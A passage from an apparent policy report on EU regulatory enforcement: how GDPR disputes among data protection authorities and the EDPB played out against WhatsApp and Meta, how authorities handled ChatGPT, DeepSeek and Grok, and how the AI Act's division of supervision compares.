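The Irish draft proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million (Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021)). Eight authorities objected: those of France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal, along with Germany's federal authority and its state authority in Baden-Württemberg. They disputed the size of the fine, the scope of the inquiry and the draft's omission of some infringements. They also disputed the Irish view that WhatsApp's processing made data about non-users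 anonymous, which would have put that data outside the GDPR.

The Irish authority suggested compromises in April 2021. Italy withdrew one of its objections, but no single compromise satisfied all the authorities concerned. The dates in the table come mainly from the European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2021).

| Stage | Dates | Days |
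|---|---|---|
| Authorities object to the draft and negotiate | 24 December 2020 to 3 June 2021 | 161 |
| EDPB staff check that the file is complete | 3 to 14 June 2021 | 11 |
| EDPB decides | 14 June to 28 July 2021 | 44 |
| Irish authority adopts its final decision | 28 July to 20 August 2021 | 23 |
| Total | | 239 |

Two-thirds of this time passed before the dispute reached the EDPB. During that period, WhatsApp had five weeks to comment on everything the Irish authority planned to send to the EDPB. The EDPB's staff then checked that WhatsApp had been given that chance, because a court could annul a decision that ignored the company's right to be heard.

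The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) told the Irish authority to raise its proposed fine on WhatsApp. One reason was that WhatsApp and its parent, Facebook Inc., counted as a single undertaking, so the whole group's turnover was relevant to the fine (Mondaq's *Data protection key findings from the ECPB's WhatsApp Ireland decision*). The final fine was €225 million, at least four and a half times the amount in the Irish authority's draft. WhatsApp also got three months to comply instead of six, according to Lewis Silkin's *Record €225 million fine imposed by DPC in WhatsApp transparency decision*.

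The change for users was small relative to the fine. The inquiry was about transparency, so the order entitled people to a better explanation of what WhatsApp did with their data, but it did not settle whether WhatsApp had a legal basis for doing it.

### Facebook and Instagram, 2022

The next dispute was about whether Meta, as Facebook's parent is now called, needed people's consent for behavioural advertising, which it selects by tracking what they do on its services. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data without consent if this is necessary to perform a contract with the person. Meta argued that its advertising met this condition. If so, a company could largely avoid asking for consent by writing the advertising into its terms of service.

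In its drafts, the Irish authority accepted Meta's position at least in part. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025), it concluded that the complainants had not shown that Meta was unable to rely on the contract. It reached the same conclusion in a parallel case about WhatsApp. Several other authorities objected, particularly over behavioural advertising.

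On 5 December 2022, the EDPB reversed the Irish authority in all three cases. It told the authority to delete its findings on the contract, find that the companies had infringed the GDPR and take corrective measures. The Irish draft had proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million over Facebook, and the final fine was €210 million.

The EDPB also found that the Irish investigations had been too narrow. It ordered new ones into whether the services used especially sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation. The Irish authority complied with the rest of the decisions but challenged this order in court.

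The other authorities received the Facebook draft 14 months before the EDPB's decision. The EDPB has at most two and a half months to decide once it has a complete file, so at least 11 of those months must have passed before its deadline started to run. As in the WhatsApp case, most of the delay came before the formal dispute procedure.

In October 2023, long after Meta's three-month deadline to comply with the decision, the EDPB found that the company was still using its users' data for behavioural advertising without a valid legal basis.

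### Hamburg's emergency ban, 2021

Authorities had already tested the emergency route by then. In May 2021, the data protection authority of Hamburg, a German city-state, ordered Facebook to stop using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. WhatsApp's new privacy policy would let businesses process users' data on Facebook's infrastructure (Newman, 2021, *WhatsApp avoids EU data ban as EDPB rejects Hamburg regulator's emergency measure*). Hamburg's order could last only three months, and on 7 June the authority asked the EDPB for a lasting measure across the EU (Allen & Overy, *Outcomes of the EDPB's first urgent binding decision under GDPR*).

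The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) refused in July. It thought Facebook was very likely already using WhatsApp data for some shared purposes, such as security and improving its products. However, WhatsApp's notices and the companies' statements were so contradictory that the EDPB could not establish what the companies were doing, according to its *EDPB adopts urgent binding decision* (2021).

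Hamburg also failed to show urgency. The new terms had similar problems to the old ones, which suggested that the situation had not suddenly worsened. The GDPR presumes urgency if an authority does not answer another's formal request for help in time, but Hamburg did not show that this had happened.

This reasoning can favour companies whose explanations are unclear. WhatsApp's contradictory notices were part of the problem, but they were also partly why the EDPB could not prove an infringement. However, an EU-wide ban is a severe measure to impose when nobody is sure what the company is doing.

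Hamburg's request brought users no lasting protection. The EDPB asked the Irish authority to investigate as a priority, and 17 months later, in December 2022, it ordered an investigation of WhatsApp that covered some of the same issues, including the data WhatsApp exchanged with its sister companies to improve its service.

### Norway's emergency ban, 2023

Norway is not in the EU, but the GDPR applies there because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area. On 14 July 2023, the Norwegian data protection authority temporarily banned Meta from using Norwegians' data for behavioural advertising on the basis of a contract or "legitimate interest". Neither legal basis requires consent. Legitimate interest allows a company to use data for its own purposes if people's rights do not outweigh those purposes.

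The ban covered only Norway and could last three months. On 26 September, the Norwegian authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a permanent measure covering the whole EEA. The EDPB agreed on 27 October and gave the Irish authority two weeks to impose a ban, according to its *EDPB Urgent Binding Decision on processing of personal data for behavioural advertising* (2023). The Irish authority did so on 10 November, 119 days after Norway's July order. Norway's ban would probably have expired by then, so even a fast emergency procedure can leave people briefly unprotected.

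Norway had much stronger evidence than Hamburg. The EDPB had already decided in December 2022 that a contract could not justify Meta's behavioural advertising, and the Irish authority had found that Meta had not shown compliance. The Irish authority had also missed the deadline for answering a formal request from Norway, so the presumption of urgency applied (European Data Protection Board's *EDPB publishes urgent binding decision regarding Meta* (2023)).

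The two cases suggest that the emergency route works better when an authority is enforcing a rule that others have already settled than when it first has to find out what a company is doing. Norway needed less than four months, but it relied on decisions about complaints from 2018.

This time, users saw a change. In November 2023, Meta began asking European users to choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a version without advertisements. That led to a new dispute about whether people consent freely if the alternative costs money. The EDPB issued an opinion on the question in 2024, and Meta challenged it in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The court dismissed the challenge in April 2025, and Meta appealed.

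### When another authority may go to court

Three judgments have clarified how authorities share power under the GDPR. The earliest came from a case that the Belgian authority brought in 2015 over Facebook's tracking of internet users, including people without an account. When the GDPR began to apply, Facebook argued that only the Irish authority could continue such a case.

The Court of Justice ruled on 15 June 2021, in *Facebook Belgium* (case C-645/19), that the lead authority generally has power over cross-border processing. Another authority can take a company to its national courts only if the GDPR gives it the power to act, mainly in local cases and emergencies, and it follows the rules on cooperation. It can do so even if the company has no office in its country.

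The court also said that the lead authority must cooperate sincerely and cannot ignore the others' views. In practice, the ruling meant that the other authorities could no longer use independent lawsuits as a general way around a slow lead authority. This made Article 66 more important, and Hamburg and Norway relied on it.

### Whether the EDPB can widen an investigation

The second judgment arose when the Irish authority challenged new investigations that the EDPB had ordered in December 2022. The authority argued that the EDPB does not have a general supervisory role like that of a national court (IAPP's *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC*). This was a reasonable point, because authorities must be independent, their staff is limited, and an outside body that can order investigations can disrupt their priorities.

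The General Court rejected the challenge on 29 January 2025. According to a case summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the court concluded that the EDPB can tell a lead authority to fill a gap in its analysis and, if necessary, investigate further. This is because the EDPB has to settle all relevant and reasoned objections, and a narrow investigation can make it impossible to tell whether a company broke the law.

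The EDPB can order a new investigation only if another authority's valid objection identifies a clear and potentially serious gap, and the EU's courts can review the order. During the new investigation, the lead authority must still decide the settled parts of the case on time.

The court also said that the Irish authority could still set its own priorities, which only national courts can review. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) can therefore order an investigation but cannot be sure it will happen soon. More than two years passed between the EDPB's order and the judgment. The Irish authority does not appear to have appealed, since the EDPB lists the case as closed and marks other rulings as under appeal.

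### Whether companies can challenge the EDPB directly

WhatsApp asked the General Court to annul the EDPB's 2021 decision. The court refused to hear the case in December 2022, reasoning that the decision was only an intermediate step and was addressed to authorities. On that view, WhatsApp could challenge only the final Irish decision, in an Irish court.

The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 10 February 2026, in case C-97/23 P. According to the court's press release, *GDPR* (2026), the EDPB had definitively settled the questions before it, and the Irish authority could not reach a different result. The EDPB's decision therefore changed WhatsApp's legal position directly, even though it was not addressed to the company.

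The Court of Justice sent WhatsApp's case back to the General Court, which still has to decide whether the EDPB's decision was lawful, including whether WhatsApp broke the GDPR. By February 2026, four and a half years after the EDPB's decision, the EU's courts had not begun to examine those questions.

The ruling is fair to companies, because the body that effectively raised WhatsApp's fine should have to defend its reasons in court. It also lets a company bring two challenges, one against the EDPB in Luxembourg and one against the lead authority in a national court.

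Complainants have less certain rights. In July 2025, the General Court ruled in favour of a complainant who wanted to see the EDPB's file on the Facebook decision. The EDPB had refused on the ground that its decision did not harm her. The court held that her right to see the file did not depend on harm, but the European Commission has appealed.

### Two years without a binding decision

The European Data Protection Board adopted ten binding decisions from 2021 to 2023, including two urgent ones, and none in 2024 or 2025. The Board presents the drop as progress in building consensus and says regular dialogue has helped authorities resolve cases more efficiently at national level.

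A fall in cases cannot explain the pause, because authorities registered 18% more cross-border cases and started 32% more one-stop-shop procedures in 2025 than in 2024, based on the figures in McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* (2026). But most of these cases are small and were unlikely to cause a dispute.

The number of large, contested drafts matters more, and it has always been low. Eight of the ten earlier decisions concerned Meta companies, and three of those eight came from complaints that noyb filed in 2018 with the same basic argument. The pause may therefore be partly because a backlog of disputes about Meta has cleared.

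Authorities may also be settling their disagreements earlier. In 2025 they sent each other 4,200 voluntary requests for assistance and 376 formal ones. They therefore communicate often outside the formal procedures, though the figures don't show that this resolved any objections. An authority can also withdraw an objection in return for a change to the draft, and the count of binding decisions would not include such a case.

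The Irish authority may have changed its drafts too. In 2021 and 2022, the EDPB repeatedly told it to raise its fines and rejected its view of when companies could rely on a contract. The authority could then predict which drafts its peers would reject. No authority objected to its 2024 draft decision on LinkedIn, and its 2025 penalty against TikTok did not need a binding EDPB decision.

If this explanation is right, the EDPB's account is true but incomplete. The authorities do agree more, partly because the earlier disputes settled their disagreements. They might disagree again if a case raised a new legal question.

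Authorities may also disagree without objecting, because an objection takes work, has to meet a demanding legal test and can delay a decision by months. The EDPB's figures on cooperation do not include the number of objections, withdrawals or revised drafts, so they cannot show whether authorities that did not object agreed. On the available evidence, a small number of contested cases and better-adapted Irish drafts explain the pause at least as well as a general improvement in cooperation.

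### What the procedure adds and what it costs

A dispute procedure can produce a decision that the lead authority would not have made alone. In the WhatsApp and Facebook cases, it added at least €349 million to two fines. It also established that Meta could not use its terms of service to avoid asking for consent, a finding that affected people throughout the EEA. Without the Article 65 procedure, the Irish drafts would probably have become the final decisions, and the other authorities could have done little about it.

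The EDPB took six weeks to decide the WhatsApp dispute, but the whole stage from draft to final decision took almost eight months. A deadline for the EDPB alone does little to shorten the process, because most of the delay comes from the exchanges between authorities beforehand.

Litigation greatly prolongs these disputes. Companies have challenged seven of the eight decisions that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted under Article 65 between 2021 and 2023, as well as the urgent decision that followed Norway's ban. The EDPB's secretariat drafts the binding decisions and, with outside lawyers, defends them against some of the world's richest companies. In 2025, the EDPB had a secretariat of 47 people and a budget of €8.8 million. The head of the secretariat has said that staffing no longer matches the workload, although staffing was due to grow in 2026.

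For a complainant, the delay is worth accepting when the lead authority's draft decision is too lenient, since a late decision in her favour is better than a quick one that lets the practice continue. The procedure helps her much less if the lead authority has not produced a draft. Another authority can then try an emergency measure, but it needs evidence of an infringement and of urgency, and the lead authority may hold the information it lacks.

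## How data protection authorities handled ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

The GDPR cases against LinkedIn and Meta were mostly about advertising. Since 2023, data protection authorities have also dealt with companies that build general-purpose models and offer chatbots that run on them. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so it had no lead authority until February 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek still had no lead authority in mid-2026. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for the social network X, which offers the chatbot Grok.

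### Italy's ChatGPT ban, 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the Garante was also concerned about the legal basis for the processing, the information OpenAI gave people and the lack of age checks. OpenAI suspended access in Italy. On 11 April, the Garante suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to make several changes.

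Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, introduced an age check and gave people a way to keep their data out of training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with these changes, and the timing supports that.

Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened their own inquiries in 2023. The French authority had received at least five complaints. The Polish case began after Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, complained that ChatGPT had made up details of his life.

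The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate this work. Its May 2024 report contained only preliminary views, because the national investigations were ongoing. By March 2026, no authority except Italy's had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT.

### How Italy lost the case to Ireland

OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach and six days before the Italian ban. The subsidiary provided ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area from 15 February 2024, according to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. On the same day, the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and so became the lead authority.

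The Garante had begun formal sanction proceedings 20 days earlier, and it carried on. On 2 November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante made the decision public on 20 December, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported. It found that OpenAI had:

- not reported the data breach to it
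- not identified a legal basis for training its models before it began to process personal data
- given people inadequate information
- had no system to check users' ages
- not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023

On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. It held that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish authority as soon as that authority became the lead authority. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

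The Garante had tried to divide the case. It sent Ireland its files on the infringements it considered ongoing, and kept the case on those it considered to have ended before February 2024. It argued that the one-stop-shop could not apply to conduct that ended before OpenAI had an EU establishment.

The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that set up in the EU while a case is pending. Under that opinion, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The EDPB had written that the question "mainly" concerned continuing infringements, and the court took this to mean finished ones could be covered too. The court added that a court should be able to tell which authority is competent without first examining the infringement. It also noted that other authorities with open cases against OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

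A footnote in the taskforce's 2024 report gave the Garante's view some support. It recommended transferring cases about infringements "of a continuing or continuous nature", which suggests that cases about finished infringements could stay where they were. The court did not discuss that report.

*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), a critique by Christakis and Monga, argues that the Irish authority's power comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, so it may not extend to conduct that ended before that establishment existed. In that case, nobody could penalise OpenAI for what it did at launch. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the case has passed to the Irish authority, which will presumably deal with it.

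The 2019 opinion supports the law firm's reading, because it says the proceedings would continue before the new lead authority. But the opinion is guidance rather than legislation, and the Rome court did not explain what would give Ireland power over earlier conduct. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for all member states.

The Garante said in March that it would consider an appeal once it had seen the court's reasons, which became public on 28 May. No appeal appears to have been reported since. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the Luxembourg data protection authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. That authority can correct those errors and decide again, but under the Rome court's reasoning the Garante can't.

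The judgment did not affect the 2023 ban or require OpenAI to undo its changes to ChatGPT. Italy therefore achieved more with its 12-day ban than with the sanction that followed 19 months later.

### DeepSeek, 2025

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in late January 2025. On 28 January, the Garante asked the two companies behind it what data they collected, how they trained the model and whether they stored data in China. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores and were not covered by the GDPR. The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website, and on 30 January it banned the companies from processing Italian users' data.

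The companies' legal argument was weak because the GDPR applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek did.

Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, list 12 other EU countries in which investigations followed. The word "investigation" covers very different things here, as their own details show:

| Response in early 2025 | Countries |
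|---|---|
| Request for information | Ireland, Croatia |
| Complaint from a consumer organisation | Belgium, Spain, Portugal |
| Formal or coordinated investigation | Greece, Germany |
| Announcement that the authority was examining the service | France, Netherlands, Poland |
| Public warning or advice | Luxembourg, Lithuania |

The Belgian authority reportedly opened an investigation into DeepSeek a day after the complaint. The Irish authority sent its questions on 29 January 2025, but no follow-up had been made public a year later. Because DeepSeek had no EU establishment, each authority could act alone but could not decide for the others.

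On 12 February 2025, the EDPB widened the ChatGPT taskforce into a general AI enforcement taskforce and stressed that authorities needed a "quick response team" for urgent matters. It aimed in particular to coordinate cases against AI companies without an EU establishment.

In May 2025, the Berlin data protection authority asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores or make its data processing lawful. DeepSeek did neither, so on 27 June the authority reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Such a notice is not an order, and both companies left the apps in their stores.

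Berlin's legal argument was also weak because it relied mainly on the GDPR's rules about transferring data abroad. Christakis and Raj point out that EDPB guidelines do not treat it as a transfer when a foreign company collects data directly from its users. The GDPR's rules on security, information and legal basis would still apply, so the security rule, which the Garante had relied on, was a safer choice.

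### Whether the DeepSeek measures worked

By 14 February 2025, DeepSeek's privacy policy had a section for European users, and in late May the company appointed a representative in the EU. But its December 2025 policy still gave European users no clear way to refuse the use of their data for training specifically. The Italian ban was still in force a year after it began.

*DeepSeek One Year Later* reports that regulatory pressure kept the company's market share in the West low, while worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after the release of its R1 model. Neither point is good evidence of the Italian ban's effect. The worldwide figure mostly reflects countries where the GDPR does not apply, and low use in the West could have other causes, such as bans on government devices, worries about Chinese access to data, or competition from American chatbots. A better test would compare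 use in Italy before and after the ban with use in Spain, which had no ban.

The ban also did not stop Italian firms from using DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes the models' trained parameters, so a firm could download a model and run it in its own product. The firm's users would then send no data to China, which would remove one of the Garante's concerns, but any fault in how DeepSeek trained the model would remain.

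South Korea's privacy regulator got much more from DeepSeek. It sent the company questions on 31 January 2025, and DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean app stores on 15 February at the regulator's request, although existing users kept access. Over the next ten weeks, DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy, let users opt out of training, added an age check and stopped sending the content of users' prompts to another Chinese company. The app returned on 28 April.

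Christakis and Raj attribute the difference to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement, accountability and DeepSeek's commercial interests. The number of authorities may also have mattered. An agreement with the Korean regulator settled the matter for the whole country, while after an agreement with the Garante, DeepSeek could still have faced action in 12 other EU countries. But the Garante also moved to a ban after two days, whereas the Korean regulator negotiated for weeks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having one regulator.

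### Grok's training data, 2024 and 2025

X used its European users' public posts to train Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2024, the Irish authority made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop this. X agreed to permanently stop using the posts, and the case ended in September on that basis. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used this power against an AI company before.

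The agreement covered users across the EU because the Irish authority was acting as the lead authority. It left open whether the training had been lawful, since the court did not have to rule on that. In April 2025, the Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok.

### Grok's sexualised images, 2026

Around the start of 2026, X users began asking Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images of women and children within days (LexisNexis, 2026). Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) reported that Musk was planning to block such images where they were illegal.

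The European Commission opened a formal case against X on 26 January 2026 to establish whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). In September 2025, the Commission had already asked X about antisemitic posts by Grok, IT-Online reported.

The Commission saw no need for immediate measures because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. This was lenient, since the harm had already happened and the Commission had asked about Grok four months earlier.

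The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a GDPR inquiry on 17 February into whether X had a legal basis for processing people's data in this way, built data protection into the design of the service and carried out an impact assessment. French police raided X's Paris offices in a criminal investigation, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026).

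The DSA has a rule to prevent duplicate cases. Politis' *'X' Rated* explains that once the Commission opens formal proceedings, national regulators lose their power to enforce the DSA over the same suspected infringements. The rule does not affect cases under other laws. The Commission, under the DSA, and the Irish authority, under the GDPR, are both examining whether X considered the risks before it launched the feature. If it did not, X could face two penalties.

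### What the AI Office could do about Grok

The AI Office had almost no formal role in early 2026, because the Commission could not yet enforce model providers' duties. The duty to label AI-generated content had not taken effect either, and no AI Act rule specifically prohibited sexualised images of real people. The AI Office could ask questions and hold informal talks, but could not compel an answer or impose a fine. The Commission based the case it announced in January on the DSA.

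The AI Act's ban on systems that generate such images took effect on 2 December 2026, so it does not apply to the images from January. If the same thing happened today, the AI Office would be exclusively competent for the provider of Grok, both on X and in the separate Grok app. Its power over the app closes one gap in the DSA, which covers AI harms on platforms but not standalone chatbots, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026).

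If an unrelated Spanish company's image-editing app used xAI's model to produce the same images, Spain's national authority would have to enforce the ban against that company.

The AI Act does not replace the other cases, even for Grok on X. The Irish data protection authority, the Commission's DSA team and the French prosecutors would all keep their powers.

### When unlawful training affects a later product

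The clearest legal answer on how a fault in a model carries over to another company's product comes from data protection law. In June 2024, the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It then asked the EDPB for Europe-wide guidance, which the EDPB gave in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). Among other questions, the opinion addresses whether training a model on personal data without a legal basis makes later use of the model unlawful too.

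The answer depends on whether personal data remain in the model, for example because it can reproduce details about real people. It can also depend on who uses the model. Under the GDPR, a *controller* is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed.

| Scenario | Who uses the model | Personal data still in the model? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company that trained it | Yes | May make the later use unlawful, depending on the case |
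| 2 | Another company | Yes | May make the later use unlawful; the authority considers whether that company checked the model's origins |
| 3 | Either | No, the model is anonymous | Should not affect the later use |

In scenario 1, the company may argue that it has a legitimate interest in running the model. When the authority weighs that interest against people's rights, it should count the unlawful training against the company. If the authority orders the company to delete the data, the company can't keep using it in the model.

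Scenario 2 resembles the hiring case. Suppose the US company trained its model on CVs taken from a job site without a legal basis, and the model can still reproduce parts of them. The Portuguese firm is responsible for its own use of the data in the model. A data protection authority should consider whether the firm checked the model appropriately before using it, for example by asking where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. The check may have to be more thorough if the risk to the people whose data is in the model is greater.

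Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. The EDPB says that authorities may take this declaration into account but that it does not prove compliance, so the firm could not rely on it alone.

After a public finding against a model's developer, a downstream company can no longer claim ignorance. The Garante's 2024 decision was such a finding about the training of ChatGPT's models, but the Rome court annulled it. Data protection authorities therefore can't rely on it to establish an infringement when they assess what a downstream company should have known.

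In scenario 3, the unlawful training does not affect whether the later use is lawful, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. The company must show that the model is anonymous, not just claim it. If it collects new personal data from its users, the GDPR applies to those data, but the unlawful training does not make their use unlawful.

An authority that finds unlawful training can also act against the developer by imposing a fine, restricting the processing or ordering the deletion of the unlawfully processed data. If deleting only those data is impossible, it can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or even the model, if proportionate. It may consider whether a milder measure, such as retraining, would solve the problem.

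Such an order would go much further than a national authority's order under the AI Act against one application, because every product that depended on the developer's copy of the model would lose it. But the one-stop-shop could still divide the case between authorities. If the Irish data protection authority were the lead authority for the developer, the Portuguese authority could act against the Portuguese firm but would normally have to ask the Irish authority to deal with the model.

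The opinion covers only training that had no legal basis, not other infringements such as giving people inadequate information. It also leaves most of the outcome to case-by-case assessment, so a downstream company can't be sure in advance how much checking is enough.

Most importantly for the hiring case, the test concerns personal data rather than the model's behaviour. A developer could remove every trace of the original CVs from a model that still ranks women lower. Under scenario 3, the unlawful training would then no longer matter, although the bias still would. The GDPR would still apply to new applicants' CVs, so a data protection authority could examine the hiring tool, but it might not be able to have the model repaired.

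### Speed, duplication and reach

| Case | Lead authority | First measure or undertaking | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None until February 2024 | Italian ban, 10 days after the data breach | Privacy notice, training opt-out, age check |
| DeepSeek | None | Italian ban, 2 days after the first questions | EU section in its privacy policy, EU representative |
| Grok's training data | Ireland | X's undertaking, after a court application in August 2024 | Stopped training on the posts, EU-wide |
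| Grok's images | Ireland, for the GDPR | Investigations opened in January and February 2026 | Filters, before the formal cases began |

The Italian authority acted fastest, and it had no lead authority to wait for. But lead authorities can also act quickly. The Irish authority finished its case over Grok's training data within about a month. In all three quick cases, the authority imposed a temporary ban or accepted a promise, so it did not have to prove an infringement first. The only full sanction, against OpenAI, came 19 months after the ban, and a court later annulled it for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's conduct.

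The absence of a lead authority also led to more duplication. Several authorities investigated ChatGPT separately, and DeepSeek faced questions or complaints in about a dozen countries. Much of this work produced no published result. One benefit of having no lead authority was that an authority that thought the others too slow could act alone, as the Garante did twice. Under the one-stop-shop, an authority outside Ireland would generally have needed the urgency procedure to act alone against X.

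The Irish interventions affected the models more than the Italian bans did. The ban on DeepSeek restricted a service in one country, while the agreements with X and Meta determined which data the companies could use for training and applied across the EU. When Meta resumed training in May 2025, it had also added output filters, better notices and an easier way for people to object.

Timing helps explain the difference. Ireland stepped in before Meta had begun the training, when the company could still easily change its plans. By the time Italy acted on ChatGPT, OpenAI had already trained the model, and an opt-out could only keep people's data out of later training. No measure in these cases required a company to delete or retrain a finished model, although the EDPB considers that authorities have the power to order this.

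## How far the data protection record applies to AI, and what could be changed

The slow GDPR cases are the main evidence that a national authority might wait years for the AI Office. In June 2026, Cian O'Brien, a deputy commissioner at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, said that regulators and companies should draw on eight years of GDPR enforcement as the AI Act takes effect (Figueiredo, *AI Act alignment will require lessons learned from GDPR, Irish regulator says*, 2026). How much they can learn from it depends on how similar the two enforcement systems are.

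The prediction of similar delays rests on two premises:

1. Splitting supervision among several authorities caused the GDPR's delays.
2. The AI Act splits supervision in the same relevant way.

Each premise is partly true, but together they support a narrower conclusion than "the same thing will happen again".

### Whether the split caused the delays

The dates in the LinkedIn and Facebook cases suggest that dividing supervision between authorities does not fully explain the delays. In both cases, most of the time passed inside the Irish authority, before the others had a draft to dispute. The dispute between authorities may have added about a year to the Facebook case. A single European regulator with the same staff and no deadline might have been just as slow.

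The split did make delays harder to work around, because a slow lead authority held up the case for every country and the other authorities could not take over the investigation. In a domestic case, a slow authority fails only its own residents.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives a rough idea of how fast a central regulator would have been, because the Commission itself enforces the main duties of the largest platforms. The Commission opened a case against X on 18 December 2023 and fined the company €120 million just under two years later, on 5 December 2025. The decision covered only X's paid verification badges, its advertisement archive and researchers' access to its data. At that point, the Commission was still investigating illegal content on X.

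The Commission's case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, was much faster. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme in the EU, and the Commission made its commitment to do so binding 105 days after opening the case. Data protection authorities also got their quickest results when a company conceded, as X did over Grok's training data.

Two cases are too few to show how fast the Commission usually is, but they suggest that a contested investigation of a large company takes years even when no other authority has a say, and that the Irish cases took longer still. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. The GDPR gave one authority control of investigations that would have been slow anyway, and set it no deadline.

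### Whether the AI Act makes the same split

The GDPR divides the same supervisory task among equal authorities by geography. The Irish and Spanish authorities apply the same rules to the same conduct, and either could decide the case if the law allowed it. The AI Act divides supervision along the supply chain, so in the Portuguese hiring case the AI Office and the Portuguese authority would apply different rules to different companies.

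This removes one cause of delay. The Portuguese authority can order the Portuguese firm to fix its tool without the AI Office's consent, and the AI Office does not have to send 27 authorities a draft decision about the US company. It also removes a safeguard, because no other authority can overrule the AI Office if it takes a lenient view of a model. When the Irish authority took a lenient view of Meta's advertising, other authorities could object and win.

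Supervision under the AI Act most resembles the GDPR's when one company makes both the model and the application. For a model company's own chatbot, the AI Office is like a lead authority and national authorities are like concerned authorities. Unlike concerned authorities under the GDPR, however, national authorities cannot object to a draft decision or take urgent measures against the provider.

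Third-party systems, such as the Portuguese tool, have no lead authority. In a student working paper, *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou (2025) argues that this makes the AI Act even more decentralised than the GDPR and could burden companies that have to deal with several authorities. If the Portuguese tool led to complaints in Lisbon and Madrid, the Portuguese and Spanish authorities could each open a case. This would resemble the duplicated inquiries into ChatGPT and DeepSeek more than the long wait for an Irish decision.

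| | GDPR | AI Act: same-provider systems | AI Act: third-party systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Authority of the company's main EU establishment | AI Office | Nobody overall; the AI Office for the model, national authorities for the application |
| Deadlines | From April 2027, 15 months for a draft decision, or up to 27 | Four months to answer a referral; none for the investigation | 30 days for model information in high-risk cases; none for a request to act against the model |
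| Access to the file | From April 2027, a shared electronic file | Updates on major developments for the authority that referred the case | What the AI Office considers relevant |
| Who settles disputes | The EDPB, with binding decisions | No separate body; the EU courts can review decisions | The Commission, for objections to a national measure; no separate body for disputes about the model |
| Who can act urgently | Any concerned authority, at home, for up to three months | AI Office against the provider; national authorities against unrelated deployers | National authorities against the application; the Commission against the model |
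| Incentives of the host state | Jobs and taxes from the company it supervises | No host state decides | The application maker's country may protect it, but other countries can act on their own territory |
| Independence from politics | The EU treaties require independent authorities | The AI Office is part of the Commission | National authorities must be independent; the AI Office is part of the Commission |

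Litigation should be simpler in one respect than under data protection law, where WhatsApp could challenge the EDPB's decision in Luxembourg and the Irish decision in an Irish court. Under Article 75c of the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the EU's Court of Justice reviews the AI Office's fines on providers of same-provider systems and can cancel, reduce or increase them. A company with enough money could still keep such a case going for years.

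### The argument over a central AI Office

Zhou expects the GDPR's problems to return among national authorities, because their procedures, priorities and expertise differ. Finland, for example, proposed dividing the work among ten existing bodies, including its energy and medicines authorities. Zhou expects the problems to ease for models, because only one authority makes the decisions. In Zhou's view, this leaves no room for inconsistent enforcement or poor cooperation between national authorities.

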